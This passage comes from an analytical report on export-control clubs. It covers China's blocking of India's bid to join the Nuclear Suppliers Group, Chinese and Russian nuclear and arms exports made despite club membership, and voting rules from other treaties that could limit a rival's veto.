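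The weakest part of China's position is its link to Pakistan. Hibbs reports that China made clear it would not approve India's membership without, in effect, opening the way for Pakistan's. If China's only concern were to keep non-NPT states out, admitting a second one would make matters worse. China can reply that a general rule would do less damage to the treaty than an exception for one country. A good test would be whether China accepts strict common criteria that India could meet and Pakistan could not. Grossi's proposal came closest to such a test, but nobody has publicly identified the government that objected, so it does not show whether China would accept such criteria.

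### Opposition on the merits

Some arms control experts opposed India's bid for reasons unrelated to China or Pakistan. In *Joining the Club*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Alyssa Ayres reported that eighteen senior specialists had argued that another exception for India would weaken efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. She disagreed, and thought the legal changes India had made to join these efforts were a net gain.

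Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, rejected both governments' positions. He dismissed the demand that new members belong to the NPT as a "canard", since what a state does matters more than which treaty it has signed. But he also thought that India's call for a decision on merit begged the question of how to measure merit. If the group only wants sound export controls, he argued, an applicant needs only to tighten its own, however many weapons it is building. He considered this too narrow and wanted applicants to help reduce nuclear dangers, for example in these ways:

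- signing and ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty
- ending their obstruction of talks on a ban on producing material for bombs
- taking steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war

Under Krepon's approach, the group would get something in return for admitting India, which it could not demand once India was a member. But the group would be requiring more of applicants than of existing members. The United States, a member, had not ratified the test-ban treaty either, which Krepon called an embarrassment.

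Another objection is that India, as a member, would help to apply a condition that it does not meet itself. The group's members require full-scope safeguards from any buyer that is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and India formally falls into that category because the NPT does not recognise its weapons. One member's representative told Kimball that the group would have to reconsider how it defines a nuclear-weapon state.

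There is also some doubt about how India would behave. An official from one NSG government told Hibbs that inside the other supplier clubs "India has been difficult", but gave no details, citing confidentiality. Western members of the MTCR also criticised India for agreeing, shortly after it joined, to produce a long-range cruise missile with Russia. This evidence is thin, and some of India's record is better. Wassenaar adopted a new control at its 2023 plenary, which India chaired. Canada, which backed the bid, argued that Indian specialists would help the NSG strengthen its controls.

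### How many other members had doubts?

Accounts of the opposition in 2016 range from one country to a sizeable minority.

| Account | Support for India | Doubts or opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Indian foreign ministry | An "overwhelming number" of those who spoke | "One country" raised procedural hurdles; a few others raised questions of process |
| The Wire's sources | 38 members, about 30 of which spoke | Seven or eight wanted a transparent, non-discriminatory process; only China opposed even a discussion |
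| Ayres | More than 40 members | No number given |
| Diplomats who spoke to Kimball | No number given | Several governments, including some that publicly supported India, joined China in asking for more consultation |

The Wire named six of the governments that had questions about the process: Austria, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and Turkey. With China included, its figures account for 46 or 47 of the group's 48 members.

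The accounts differ partly because they count different things. A government can support India in principle and still want the group to agree on criteria first. Switzerland had promised Modi its support earlier that month, then asked about the process at the Seoul meeting. A friendly public statement may also commit a government to little, as with Slovakia's "constructive approach" ten years later. India treats such questions as procedural. *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025), a reply to parliament from India's Department of Atomic Energy, stated that "no member explicitly opposes" the bid, but added that India does not have access to the group's internal discussions.

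Hibbs is more pessimistic. He reports that in 2024 several significant suppliers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific did not support admitting India or Pakistan, although some officially backed India in principle. China's objection lets these governments endorse India without having to vote on its membership. If China gave way, some might yield to American pressure, as reluctant members did in 2008, while others might have to state their objections openly.

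### The three clubs without China

India joined the MTCR in 2016, Wassenaar in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. These are all the supplier clubs in which China has no vote. India has not been able to join the NSG, where China has a vote.

The pattern is suggestive, but besides not including China, these clubs do not require members to comply with the NPT. Of the six governments with doubts in Seoul, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Switzerland and Türkiye belong to all three clubs, and Brazil belongs to the MTCR. All six therefore let India into the other clubs they belonged to. Their hesitation evidently concerned nuclear trade and the NPT rather than India in general, and it could have delayed India's entry to the NSG even if China had no seat there.

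The NSG has also stopped admitting new members. Jordan and Namibia applied after India and are still waiting, even though both belong to the NPT. The NSG is already the largest of the four clubs, and Hibbs notes that its members have discussed whether further growth would make it less effective.

Russia, by contrast, supported India's application to the NSG and, as a member of the MTCR and Wassenaar, let India into both. So a member that is a rival of most other members will not necessarily block every applicant. India is a customer and partner of Russia, but it competes with China and has fought it on their shared border.

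Comparing the NSG with the other clubs doesn't show whether China's veto or India's status outside the NPT kept India out, because the NSG differs from them in both respects. The accounts from Seoul are better evidence of China's role. China was reportedly alone in opposing even a discussion of India's bid, and it had a clear interest in protecting Pakistan. Its objection was enough to prevent India's admission in 2016, though it is less certain that India would have been admitted otherwise.

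### What the block costs

The 2008 exemption already gives India most of the commercial benefits of membership. India has since concluded nuclear cooperation agreements with at least ten NSG suppliers. Hibbs thinks the group is very unlikely to withdraw the exemption, because withdrawal, like admission, would require consensus. Any member friendly to India could therefore block it.

Other obstacles have mattered more to India's nuclear plans. About a decade before Hibbs wrote, India planned 12 nuclear power plants with American and French companies, but none of the plants had materialised by 2024. He cites rising costs and the companies' financial problems, but officials from the supplier countries told him that the biggest obstacle was India's 2010 law on liability for accidents, which exposed equipment suppliers to stringent penalties. India has since eased the law as part of a plan to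 expand its nuclear capacity from 8.78 to 100 gigawatts by 2047, according to ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026). In 2016 India argued that quick admission would help it meet its climate targets, but the exemption already lets it import reactors and fuel.

India does lose influence, because it has no vote on changes to the lists or to the conditions that its suppliers follow. It also lacks the prestige of membership, which Hibbs considers one of India's motives, along with domestic politics.

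Excluding India loses the group little coverage, since India has promised to follow its guidelines. But nobody in the group is responsible for checking whether non-members keep such promises. Members must also consult the government that refused a dual-use sale before they approve the same sale themselves. India does not take part in this procedure, so it could unknowingly approve a sale that a member had refused. This could matter more as India's nuclear industry grows, though nobody has published evidence that such a sale has taken place.

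### Vetoes over members and vetoes over lists

China's veto of India's membership limits which countries the NSG covers but leaves the group's controls as they are. Russia's vetoes in Wassenaar do a different kind of harm, because they keep technologies that most members want to control off the club's list.

A blocked membership is also harder to work around than a blocked control. Members can write a blocked control into their own laws, as the EU and the United States have done, but they cannot admit India on their own. They can offer India trade and cooperation instead, though even that depended on an exemption that China could have vetoed. Wassenaar members likewise cannot admit Montenegro over Russia's reported veto, although Montenegro can still copy the club's lists.

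A rival may veto new members but not technical controls, or the reverse. Between 2010 and 2013, the NSG, whose members included China and Russia, reviewed its lists and agreed on 54 amendments. China's stance on India's application is therefore weak evidence that it would obstruct technical controls, and its cooperation on those controls did not show how it would treat a competitor's application.

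Blocking a new member can even protect the depth of a club's cooperation, because each new member could veto further agreements. If India really is a difficult partner, the NSG may find it easier to agree on new controls without it, whatever China's motives. But the group would go without India's expertise, and India would have no formal role when members share information about exports they have refused.

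The order in which states join also matters. Because the NSG admits members by consensus, whichever of India and Pakistan joined first could keep the other out indefinitely. Members could require the first to join not to vote on the other, but Hibbs warns that this would compromise the consensus rule. Admitting both together would avoid the problem, though members would have to accept Pakistan despite its record. China has been able to block applicants since it joined in 2004. If India had joined before China, it could have blocked China's application.

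## Whether a seat in the club restrains what a rival exports

Membership has not stopped Russia or China from making sales that mattered to them. Since joining the NSG in 2004, China has built or begun building five more power reactors for Pakistan, which does not meet the group's conditions. Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in 2001 although almost all the other members objected. But Russia has also shown signs of restraint. It waited about five years before supplying more fuel, and in 2007 it refused to sell India four more reactors until the NSG had dealt with India's case. China's export control laws also became much stricter, but it adopted many of them before it joined the NSG, or in fields covered by clubs it still hasn't joined.

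It is hard to know how much of this is due to membership. A state that joins a club may already be changing. China copied the NSG's dual-use list in 1998, six years before it joined, so its later conduct cannot all be due to membership. Outsiders also see the sales a member makes but rarely those it refuses, because the clubs keep notices of refusal confidential. The public record may therefore make membership look less effective than it is.

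### China's reactors for Pakistan

Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards, so the NSG's guidelines bar members from selling it reactors except under older commitments. Under the version in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (2000), a state that joins late only has to apply the rule to agreements it draws up after joining.

This exemption covered the first two Chinese reactors at Chashma. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* dates their contracts to 1990 and 2000, and even the further agreement on the second reactor, in May 2004, came a month before China became a member. China then went on to supply these:

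| Reactor | Capacity (megawatts) | Work began | Supplying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 3 | 340 | May 2011 | Since October 2016 |
| Chashma 4 | 340 | December 2011 | Since June 2017 |
| Karachi 2 | 1,161 | 2015 | Commercially since May 2021 |
| Karachi 3 | 1,161 | 2016 | Commercially since April 2022 |
| Chashma 5 | 1,200 | July 2023 (ground-breaking) | Expected September 2030 |

The Karachi dates come from World Nuclear News' *Ground-breaking ceremony held for Pakistan's Chashma 5*. Workers placed the dome on Chashma 5 less than three and a half years after the ground-breaking, according to Gulf News' *Pakistan’s new nuclear plant takes shape ahead of time*.

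China argues that an old nuclear agreement with Pakistan also covers the new reactors. Hibbs (2013) dates this agreement to before 2004, while in his 2024 article China dates the supply agreements to before 1992. Either date would satisfy the exemption, but the main contract for Chashma 3 and 4 dates from June 2010. The dispute is over what counts as an agreement, because the guidelines do not specify whether a general promise of cooperation is enough or the document has to name the reactor. If a general promise is enough, China could go on selling Pakistan reactors indefinitely.

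China's statements to the group in 2004 count against its claim. Hibbs (2011) reports in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* that, according to people who were present, China listed the goods it still owed Pakistan and said it did not intend to sell any power reactors beyond the first two. China had thus given much the kind of account that Congressman Lantos had asked for, but that account did not prevent the later sales.

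Members tried to close the loophole in 2006 by agreeing that anyone who claimed the exemption would have to produce documents, such as commercial contracts, according to Eurasia Review's *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. In mid-2011 China told members that it had informed the IAEA in 2004 of reactors it intended to export to Pakistan. That notice would show that China planned the exports, but not that it had a contract for them. Hibbs later told the Washington Free Beacon, in *China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement*, that China had given members nothing to corroborate its claim.

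Even with a valid exemption, a supplier must follow the guidelines by insisting on IAEA inspection of what it sells and must "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of full-scope safeguards. China has met the first condition, but there is little sign that it has pursued the second, since Pakistan still accepts inspections only at particular facilities.

The other members never agreed on a response. At the 2010 plenary several of them, including the United States, asked China to explain the sale and received only vague assurances that its exports would follow the guidelines. A State Department spokesman told The Washington Times (2010) that the new reactors appeared to exceed what the group had exempted. He said that if so, China needed a special exception approved by consensus, like India's, but China did not seek one. The American Foreign Policy Council argued that trying to expel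 China would deprive the group of its international legitimacy, and that accepting the sale would do just as much damage to its credibility.

The American argument was also weaker after 2008 because Washington had obtained an exemption for India. China had accepted that exemption while calling for "non-discrimination", and Hibbs suspected that the reactor sales were partly meant to press the group to treat Pakistan the same way. The two cases still differed, because the United States asked the other members for permission and China did not.

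In March 2026 the IAEA's board unanimously approved inspections for the Chashma 5 reactor, according to Geo News' *IAEA endorses Chashma Unit-5 safeguards, underscores Pakistan's nuclear safety record*. Pakistan's government presented this as a mark of international confidence, but the board was not deciding whether the NSG's rules allowed China to sell the reactor.

China's sales to Pakistan are the strongest evidence against the claim that admission restrains a rival's exports. China had a seat, had told members what it would sell, and sold more anyway. It has at least defended the sales under the group's rules rather than openly rejecting those rules. Apart from the exceptions made for India and Pakistan, all members require full-scope safeguards from their buyers, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. But China gives up little by following this requirement, because nearly every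 other possible buyer belongs to the NPT and already has to accept such safeguards. Pakistan is therefore one of very few buyers that could test whether China follows the rule.

### Russia's fuel for India

The Tarapur power station in western India has two American-built reactors, which the United States stopped supplying with fuel in 1980. China, then outside the NSG, reportedly sold India 30 tonnes of enriched uranium for them in 1994–95, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. Admission is supposed to prevent this kind of backfilling, but the next supplier was Russia, a founding member. In 2000 it agreed to provide fuel, and about 50 tonnes had begun to arrive by February 2001.

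India did not accept full-scope safeguards, but the guidelines allow a sale without them in exceptional cases, if the supplies are essential to operate an existing facility safely and the IAEA inspects that facility. Russia relied on this exception, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* explains. Russia's safety argument was doubtful, because an operator that runs short of fuel can normally shut a reactor down. But the guidelines do not specify who decides whether a sale is essential, so in practice the supplier does.

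Members discussed Russia's sale of uranium fuel to India at a meeting in December 2000, before the fuel left Russia. Of 34 members, 32 declared that the sale would contradict Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. The group had 39 members at the time, so a few were probably absent or took no position. The US State Department publicly called on Russia to cancel the arrangement (Reeker 2001, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*). Russia went ahead with the sale and kept its seat in the group.

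Frontline reports that the objections kept Russia from resuming supplies until March 2006, though India may not have needed more fuel at first. By 2006 the United States had promised to seek a change in the rules for India, which made its objections less convincing. India's *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs* (2006) states that Russia notified the group it was using the safety exception again. An American official called the new delivery an "irritant" but not a major issue, while Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that Russia had clearly violated the rules.

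A second Russian project in India provides better evidence of restraint. In 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to build two large reactors at Kudankulam. Russia later claimed that this agreement was exempt because it predated the NSG's 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials replied that the two sides had signed no official agreement and exchanged no money by 1992. Russia built the reactors, but when India wanted four more in 2007, President Vladimir Putin refused to authorise them. He told India's prime minister that the old deal covered only the first two and that India would first have to complete its talks with the IAEA and the NSG (World Nuclear News' *New Kudankulam units put on ice*).

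This is a rare case in which outsiders can see a sale that a member declined to make. Russia evidently wanted the business, since it had signed a memorandum about the four reactors that January. Putin also read his country's old agreement narrowly, whereas China read its own broadly three years later. But Russia lost little by waiting, because the United States was already working to open the Indian market to everyone. The refusal shows that the NSG's rules could delay a valuable sale that Russia expected to make legally later, but it is weaker evidence that Russia would have given the sale up altogether.

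### Russia's arms trade with Iran and North Korea

Wassenaar demands less of its members than the NSG does. It asks them to prevent destabilising build-ups of weapons but does not forbid sales to any country. A Russian arms sale to Iran can therefore undermine the club's aims without breaking its rules.

In 2000 Russia abandoned its promise to end arms sales to Iran, but it stayed in Wassenaar. It agreed to sell Iran short-range Tor air-defence missiles in 2005 and the much more powerful S-300 system in 2007. Russian officials said such weapons were purely defensive. The United States and Israel objected, but Wassenaar gave its other members no way to stop the sales. Its reports on arms deliveries did not cover large ground-to-air missiles.

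President Dmitry Medvedev banned the delivery of S-300 missiles to Iran in September 2010, three months after the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions on the country. Putin lifted the ban in April 2015, while Iran and the major powers were negotiating a nuclear agreement, and Iran received the missiles the next year. Russia was a member of Wassenaar throughout, so membership cannot explain why it first withheld the missiles and then delivered them. UN sanctions and Russia's relations with Washington are more likely reasons.

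Since 2022 Russia has also been buying weapons from Iran and North Korea for its war in Ukraine. SIPRI found clear evidence of banned North Korean exports to Russia in 2025. These purchases violate UN resolutions that Russia voted for. Wassenaar's rules cover only members' exports, however, so what Russia sends in return is more relevant to the club. South Korea's national security adviser said in November 2024 that Russia had supplied North Korea with air-defence missiles. Moscow has generally denied breaking the UN embargo.

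Lynn Davis hoped in 1996 that Wassenaar's members would adopt common policies towards four countries, including Iran and North Korea. Membership has not led Russia to adopt a common policy towards those two. The UN restrictions that seemed to work in 2010 are also weaker now. The UN arms embargo on Iran came back into force in 2025, but Russia does not recognise it.

This record doesn't show how Russia would have behaved outside Wassenaar. Russia may have refused other buyers because it was a member, and the best evidence of that would be in members' confidential reports. But on Iran, the case that mattered most when the United States agreed to admit Russia, the clearest restraint came from a bilateral promise and later from UN sanctions.

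### China's missile exports without a seat

China's missile exports allow a rough comparison, because China has never belonged to the MTCR but has promised the United States to follow some of its rules. The MTCR's members apply their strictest controls to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The main dispute was over the M-11, a missile China supplied to Pakistan. China said the missile's range was just under 300 kilometres. The United States answered that it could fly further with a lighter load, and so fell under the strictest controls.

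China made its main promises in return for American concessions:

| Year | What China promised | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | To observe the MTCR's guidelines | Lifted sanctions it had imposed in 1991 |
| 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres | Lifted sanctions it had imposed in 1993 over transfers to Pakistan |
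| 2000 | Not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a control list | Waived sanctions for past transfers and agreed to resume cooperation on satellite launches |

The second promise settled the argument about the M-11 because it referred to what a missile could do rather than to its advertised range. American complaints continued, but they now mostly concerned parts, materials and know-how rather than complete missiles. In September 2001, less than a year after the third promise, the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for supplying missile parts to Pakistan. China denied the charge. It published the promised control list in August 2002.

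The MTCR's members responded by leaving China's 2004 application pending. Still, the pledges suggest that a state can accept limits on its exports without getting a veto in return. These limits depended on an outside power that could detect violations and had something to offer or withhold. They were also incomplete, and the less visible trade in parts was harder to check.

Membership in the NSG cannot explain why China behaved better in the nuclear field, because American officials already considered its nuclear record the better one when it applied to join.

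### How China's export control law grew

China issued its first regulations on nuclear exports in 1997 and on dual-use nuclear goods in 1998. In 2002 it added regulations and control lists for missiles and for biological and chemical goods. It had written controls in all these fields before it joined the NSG, its only supplier club.

The Export Control Law of 2020 put these separate rules under one framework. It covers nuclear, military and dual-use goods, along with technology and services, and also applies to re-exports and transit. Regulations on dual-use items in 2024 merged existing lists, clarified how companies apply for licences, and brought the lists closer to those of Wassenaar and the other clubs, according to Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su of SIPRI.

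A stricter export law helps a government stop a company from selling missile parts without permission, but it does little when the government itself supports the sale. A Chinese state-owned company supplied the reactors in Pakistan with Beijing's backing, so a licence requirement was no obstacle. China has also used its new powers for purposes other than non-proliferation, including retaliation through its controls on critical minerals.

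Writers explaining why the law grew give membership little direct credit. Maletta and Su list better regulations, along with fairly stable relations with the United States, among the reasons China could join the NSG, so on their account legal reform came first and helped China join. In a volume edited by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues for a Dutch government research network, Dechun Zhang and Ruoxin Su attribute the first rules mainly to a worldwide trend towards non-proliferation. They see the 2020 law as a shift towards economic statecraft and national security.

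American pressure mattered in both periods. In the first, the United States used sanctions and inducements to obtain promises on missiles. In the second, China was reacting to American restrictions on its access to technology. Qiao-Franco and Creemers think the newer system's main purpose is deterrence and coercion in economic conflicts. China also borrowed some American methods. It now claims authority over foreign companies that re-export Chinese goods, and keeps a watch list of buyers that do not cooperate with its checks.

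China's own interests best explain the most recent changes. Haotian Qi, a contributor to the same volume, writes that the war in Ukraine pushed China to control some drone technologies, while China remained critical of sanctions on Iran and North Korea. No supplier club could have required this combination of policies.

None of this rules out an effect of membership. When China applied to the NSG, it promised to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in its own law. This is the legal change most closely tied to admission, although it has not affected Pakistan because of how China reads the exemption. The hope of joining other clubs may also have encouraged China to issue its 2002 regulations, since it applied to the MTCR two years later. But that hope can hardly explain why in 2024 China was still moving its lists closer to those of clubs that had not admitted it. By then its applications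 had been pending for about two decades and its interest in them had declined.

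## Voting and membership rules that would limit a rival's veto

Wassenaar's other members cannot expel Russia or take away its veto, because either step would need Russia's consent. Several other international bodies have rules that stop one state from blocking a decision, and the founders of a new supplier club could copy them. But most of these rules let a control pass despite a member's objection without requiring that member to apply it, so the control does not cover the objector's exports. The exceptions are the majority votes in the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bind the states that lose them. Both are treaties, whereas all four supplier clubs are informal.

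### Why the others cannot expel Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text has no article on expulsion or suspension. A US Commerce Department official has acknowledged that Wassenaar has no way to remove a member, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS considering ‘what comes next’ for multilateral export control regimes*. Members could add an expulsion procedure, but only if Russia agreed, because the consensus rule applies even to decisions about a member's own seat. Junusova and Reinsch of CSIS expect that Russia would not vote for its own removal or leave, because membership supports its international status and lets it veto proposals that could harm its interests.

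Wassenaar is informal, so no court could stop the other 41 members from declaring that Russia no longer belonged, but all of them would have to accept the decision. Junusova and Reinsch warn that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other members and turn "minus one" into "minus several". They add that international bodies rarely expel members, and cite as one of the few comparable cases the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016.

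### Consensus minus one

Suppose a club has 40 members, and 39 want to add a chipmaking tool to the control list. The fortieth, which makes 20% of the world's supply, objects, so the proposal fails under the consensus rule.

Consensus minus one lets a group act despite the objection of a single state. European governments were exploring the idea by 1983, according to Security and Human Rights Monitor's *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022). The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, adopted a version of it in Prague in January 1992. Its ministers or senior officials could act without the consent of the state concerned in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of CSCE commitments (CSCE, 1992). They could take only political steps that applied outside that state's territory.

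The organisation soon used the rule against Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over the war in Bosnia. On 12 May 1992, senior officials decided to act on the crisis without Yugoslavia's consent until the end of June (Perry 1998, *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*). In July the other states barred it from all meetings. Yugoslavia still received the organisation's documents and could circulate its own, and the others expected it to keep its commitments and pay its share of the budget. It returned in November 2000. OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* records no other use of the rule.

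Members could not use the Prague rule to add the chipmaking tool to the list, because voting against a new entry does not violate any commitment. A club could write a broader version that covered list entries. The proposal would then pass, but the objector would not have to control the tool.

Consensus minus one, which prevents a single member from blocking a decision, is better suited to punishing a member that breaks existing commitments, and even then it fails if another member sides with the violator. When 32 of 34 NSG members objected to Russia's fuel sale to India in 2000, at least one member besides Russia evidently did not object, so the rule would probably have failed.

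Suspending a rival also ends its veto, but the club loses some influence over it. Perry reports that critics of Yugoslavia's suspension saw little use in addressing complaints to an absent member. By 1998 the OSCE wanted its monitors back in Kosovo before it would restore Yugoslavia's seat, while Yugoslavia wanted the seat first. A suspended supplier might similarly stop reporting which exports it refuses, or stop following the control list.

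The OSCE has not suspended Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. Russia would be harder to suspend than Yugoslavia, which was not a powerful state and had no strong allies, as Security and Human Rights Monitor points out. Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, warns that Moscow might leave if the OSCE began to bend the consensus rule systematically.

### Qualified majorities

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets its parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without unanimous consent. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, an adjustment needs three majorities among the parties present and voting:

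- two-thirds of all parties
- more than half of the developing countries that qualify for special terms
- more than half of the remaining parties

The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

In the example, 39 votes out of 40 would easily be enough, and the objector would have to apply the result. But this works only if the tool is already on the list and the proposal makes the control stricter. Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires a separate amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A supplier club with the same rules could lower its performance threshold for chips over a rival's objection, but it could not make the rival control quantum computers for the first time.

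A club can also restore a large supplier's veto by requiring a majority to represent a set share of the market. Under the protocol's original rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. In 1990 the parties replaced that requirement with the two group majorities, according to the amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. If a supplier club required its majority to represent at least half of supply, a rival with 55% of supply could block a proposal alone, while one with 20% could not.

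Requiring a majority in each group of members has a similar weakness. Suppose the 40 members consist of a group of 30 close allies and a group of ten other states. A rival and four partners in the second group could block a proposal even if the other 35 members supported it.

### Tacit acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, now treats silence on a treaty amendment as consent. Under its older treaties, an amendment usually took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 convention on safety at sea received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

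The 1974 convention, known as SOLAS, reversed the burden for most technical rules. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the procedure:

1. Two-thirds of the governments present and voting in the safety committee adopt an amendment. At least a third of all parties must be present.
2. The parties then have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if the committee so decides.
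3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage.
4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

In a 40-member club with this rule, the chipmaking tool would go on the list unless at least 14 members objected or the objectors held half of world supply. The supplier with 20% could not block the listing alone, but it could exempt itself by objecting, and its exports of the tool would remain uncontrolled.

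Under SOLAS, when a party objects to an amendment, other parties no longer have to recognise its ship certificates on that matter, so its ships could have trouble in foreign ports. A supplier club could put objectors at a similar disadvantage by waiving licences for a tool only among the members that control it, much as the American licence exception of 2024 does.

Tacit acceptance differs from the OSCE's silence procedure, under which a decision passes if no state objects by a deadline. A single objection still blocks the decision, and the OSCE needs consensus even to use the procedure.

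Under tacit acceptance, amendments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Most of Wassenaar's delay comes before members adopt a control-list entry, so this does not make the IMO faster. Tacit acceptance would shorten Wassenaar's delay only if it let members adopt entries without waiting for the last objector.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure

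The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also lists what it controls, in an annex of toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Article XV provides a simplified procedure for changing that list and for other technical or administrative changes to the annexes. The convention's executive council first recommends whether to adopt a proposal. If it favours adoption and no member objects within 90 days, the change passes. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus, and any change it adopts binds every member.

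One supplier's objection would therefore delay the entry in the example but not stop it, and that supplier would still have to apply the control. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, this procedure can also be used to add items.

In November 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to its list of controlled chemicals, under rules that allow a vote if consensus fails. Britain had accused Russia of using a Novichok agent in Salisbury the year before. Russia joined the consensus, so the case does not show how it would have reacted to losing a vote.

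### Adherent status

A club can also avoid a rival's veto by never giving the rival a vote. Adherents to the MTCR and the Australia Group have no vote. The MTCR introduced adherent status in 2014. Its members invite adherents to technical meetings, brief them on changes to the control list and let them attend some presentations on licensing and enforcement, according to Brockmann and Héau.

In the example, if the objector were an adherent, the 39 members would adopt the entry among themselves and it could not block them. But the club would depend on the objector's promise to follow the list, and the objector might follow the older entries and ignore the new one.

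Adherent status has added little coverage so far. At the end of 2023 the MTCR's adherents were Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia, and all but Kazakhstan already applied the clubs' lists as EU members. No large rival supplier has formally become an adherent, though China made similar promises about missiles in the 1990s in return for relief from American sanctions. The status alone may therefore be too small a reward to attract a major supplier.

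### The rules compared

The table assumes that the objector stays in the body concerned or remains an adherent.

| Rule | Does the new entry pass? | Does it bind the objector? | Does it cover the objector's exports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, as in Wassenaar | No | No | No |
| Consensus minus one, as in the OSCE | No, unless the club extends the rule to list entries | No | No |
| Montreal Protocol, stricter limit on a listed item | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it complies |
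| Montreal Protocol, new item | Yes, if enough parties ratify it | Only if it ratifies | Only if it ratifies and complies |
| Tacit acceptance, as in SOLAS | Yes | No, if it formally objects | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, by a two-thirds vote if necessary | Yes | Yes, if it complies |
| Adherent status | Yes | Only through its own promise | Only if it chooses to follow the entry |

Tacit acceptance and a broader form of consensus minus one would produce nearly the same coverage as the "Wassenaar minus one" workaround. But they would put the entry on the club's own list, which would avoid the workaround's problems with refusal notices, EU law and countries that copy only that list.

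### Would a rival accept such rules?

The main objection to all these rules is that a rival will not join a club that can outvote it. Even an ally may refuse, as France did before it joined the nuclear suppliers in 1975.

A second objection is that an informal club cannot bind a member against its will. The Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors the OSCE, argues that consensus strengthens political commitments because no state can claim it did not agree to them. If Wassenaar's other members outvoted Russia to control a new item, Russia could leave that item out of its own law. China stretched a nuclear rule it had accepted voluntarily, so a rule imposed by a vote would probably restrain it even less.

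Nevertheless, some powers have accepted majority rules when membership offered them enough in return. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Montreal Protocol, SOLAS and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the listed chemicals with states outside it, and it gives developing countries longer deadlines and financial help. China joined in 1991, a year after the parties agreed to set up a fund to provide that help. The parties had also just given developing countries, as a group, the power to block an adjustment, so China shared in a collective veto although it had none of its own.

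The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a supplier club, because it deals with weapons and restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. It shows that rivals can accept a majority vote on a control list. But all its members have renounced chemical weapons, so adding a chemical to the list supports a ban they already accept. Russia or China may see adding advanced chips to a club's list as an attempt to hold back its own industry.

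It would also be hard for a supplier club to offer a rival a large enough benefit to give up its veto. The obvious benefit is easier access to the other members' controlled goods, which is what they least want to give a rival. Access to older or less sensitive goods would be safer to offer, but might not be enough to persuade a major supplier.

Powerful states can still influence decisions under a majority rule. In 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) agreed on a carbon-pricing system for shipping, which they planned to add to a treaty that uses tacit acceptance. National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against governments that supported the system, and that the October meeting due to adopt it adjourned without doing so. Russia and several oil producers insisted that any system rest on consensus.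 Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that members had approved a weaker text. The opponents delayed the decision and got much of what they wanted without a formal veto.

### What an old club can still change, and what a new one could choose

Wassenaar, the MTCR and the NSG can adopt expulsion, consensus minus one, qualified majorities or tacit acceptance only if Russia agrees. In the NSG, China would also have to agree. Even small procedural steps require consensus. Brockmann (2019) notes in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* that official discussions between clubs would need a mandate from all their members.

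The MTCR and the Australia Group already have an adherent status, so China could declare its adherence to either without gaining a veto. Wassenaar would need Russia's consent to create an equivalent status.

The Australia Group has more freedom to change its rules because neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Before they next consider China's application, its members could agree on a majority rule or a procedure for suspending a member. China would then have to accept these terms or stay out. But each current member would have to give up its own veto, and governments with large chemical industries might not want to.

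The founders of a new club could agree on any of these rules. If they want votes that bind the losers, they will probably need a treaty, which would take longer to negotiate and would need approval from national legislatures. In the United States, that normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A treaty would not guarantee compliance, and a state that lost an important vote could still withdraw.

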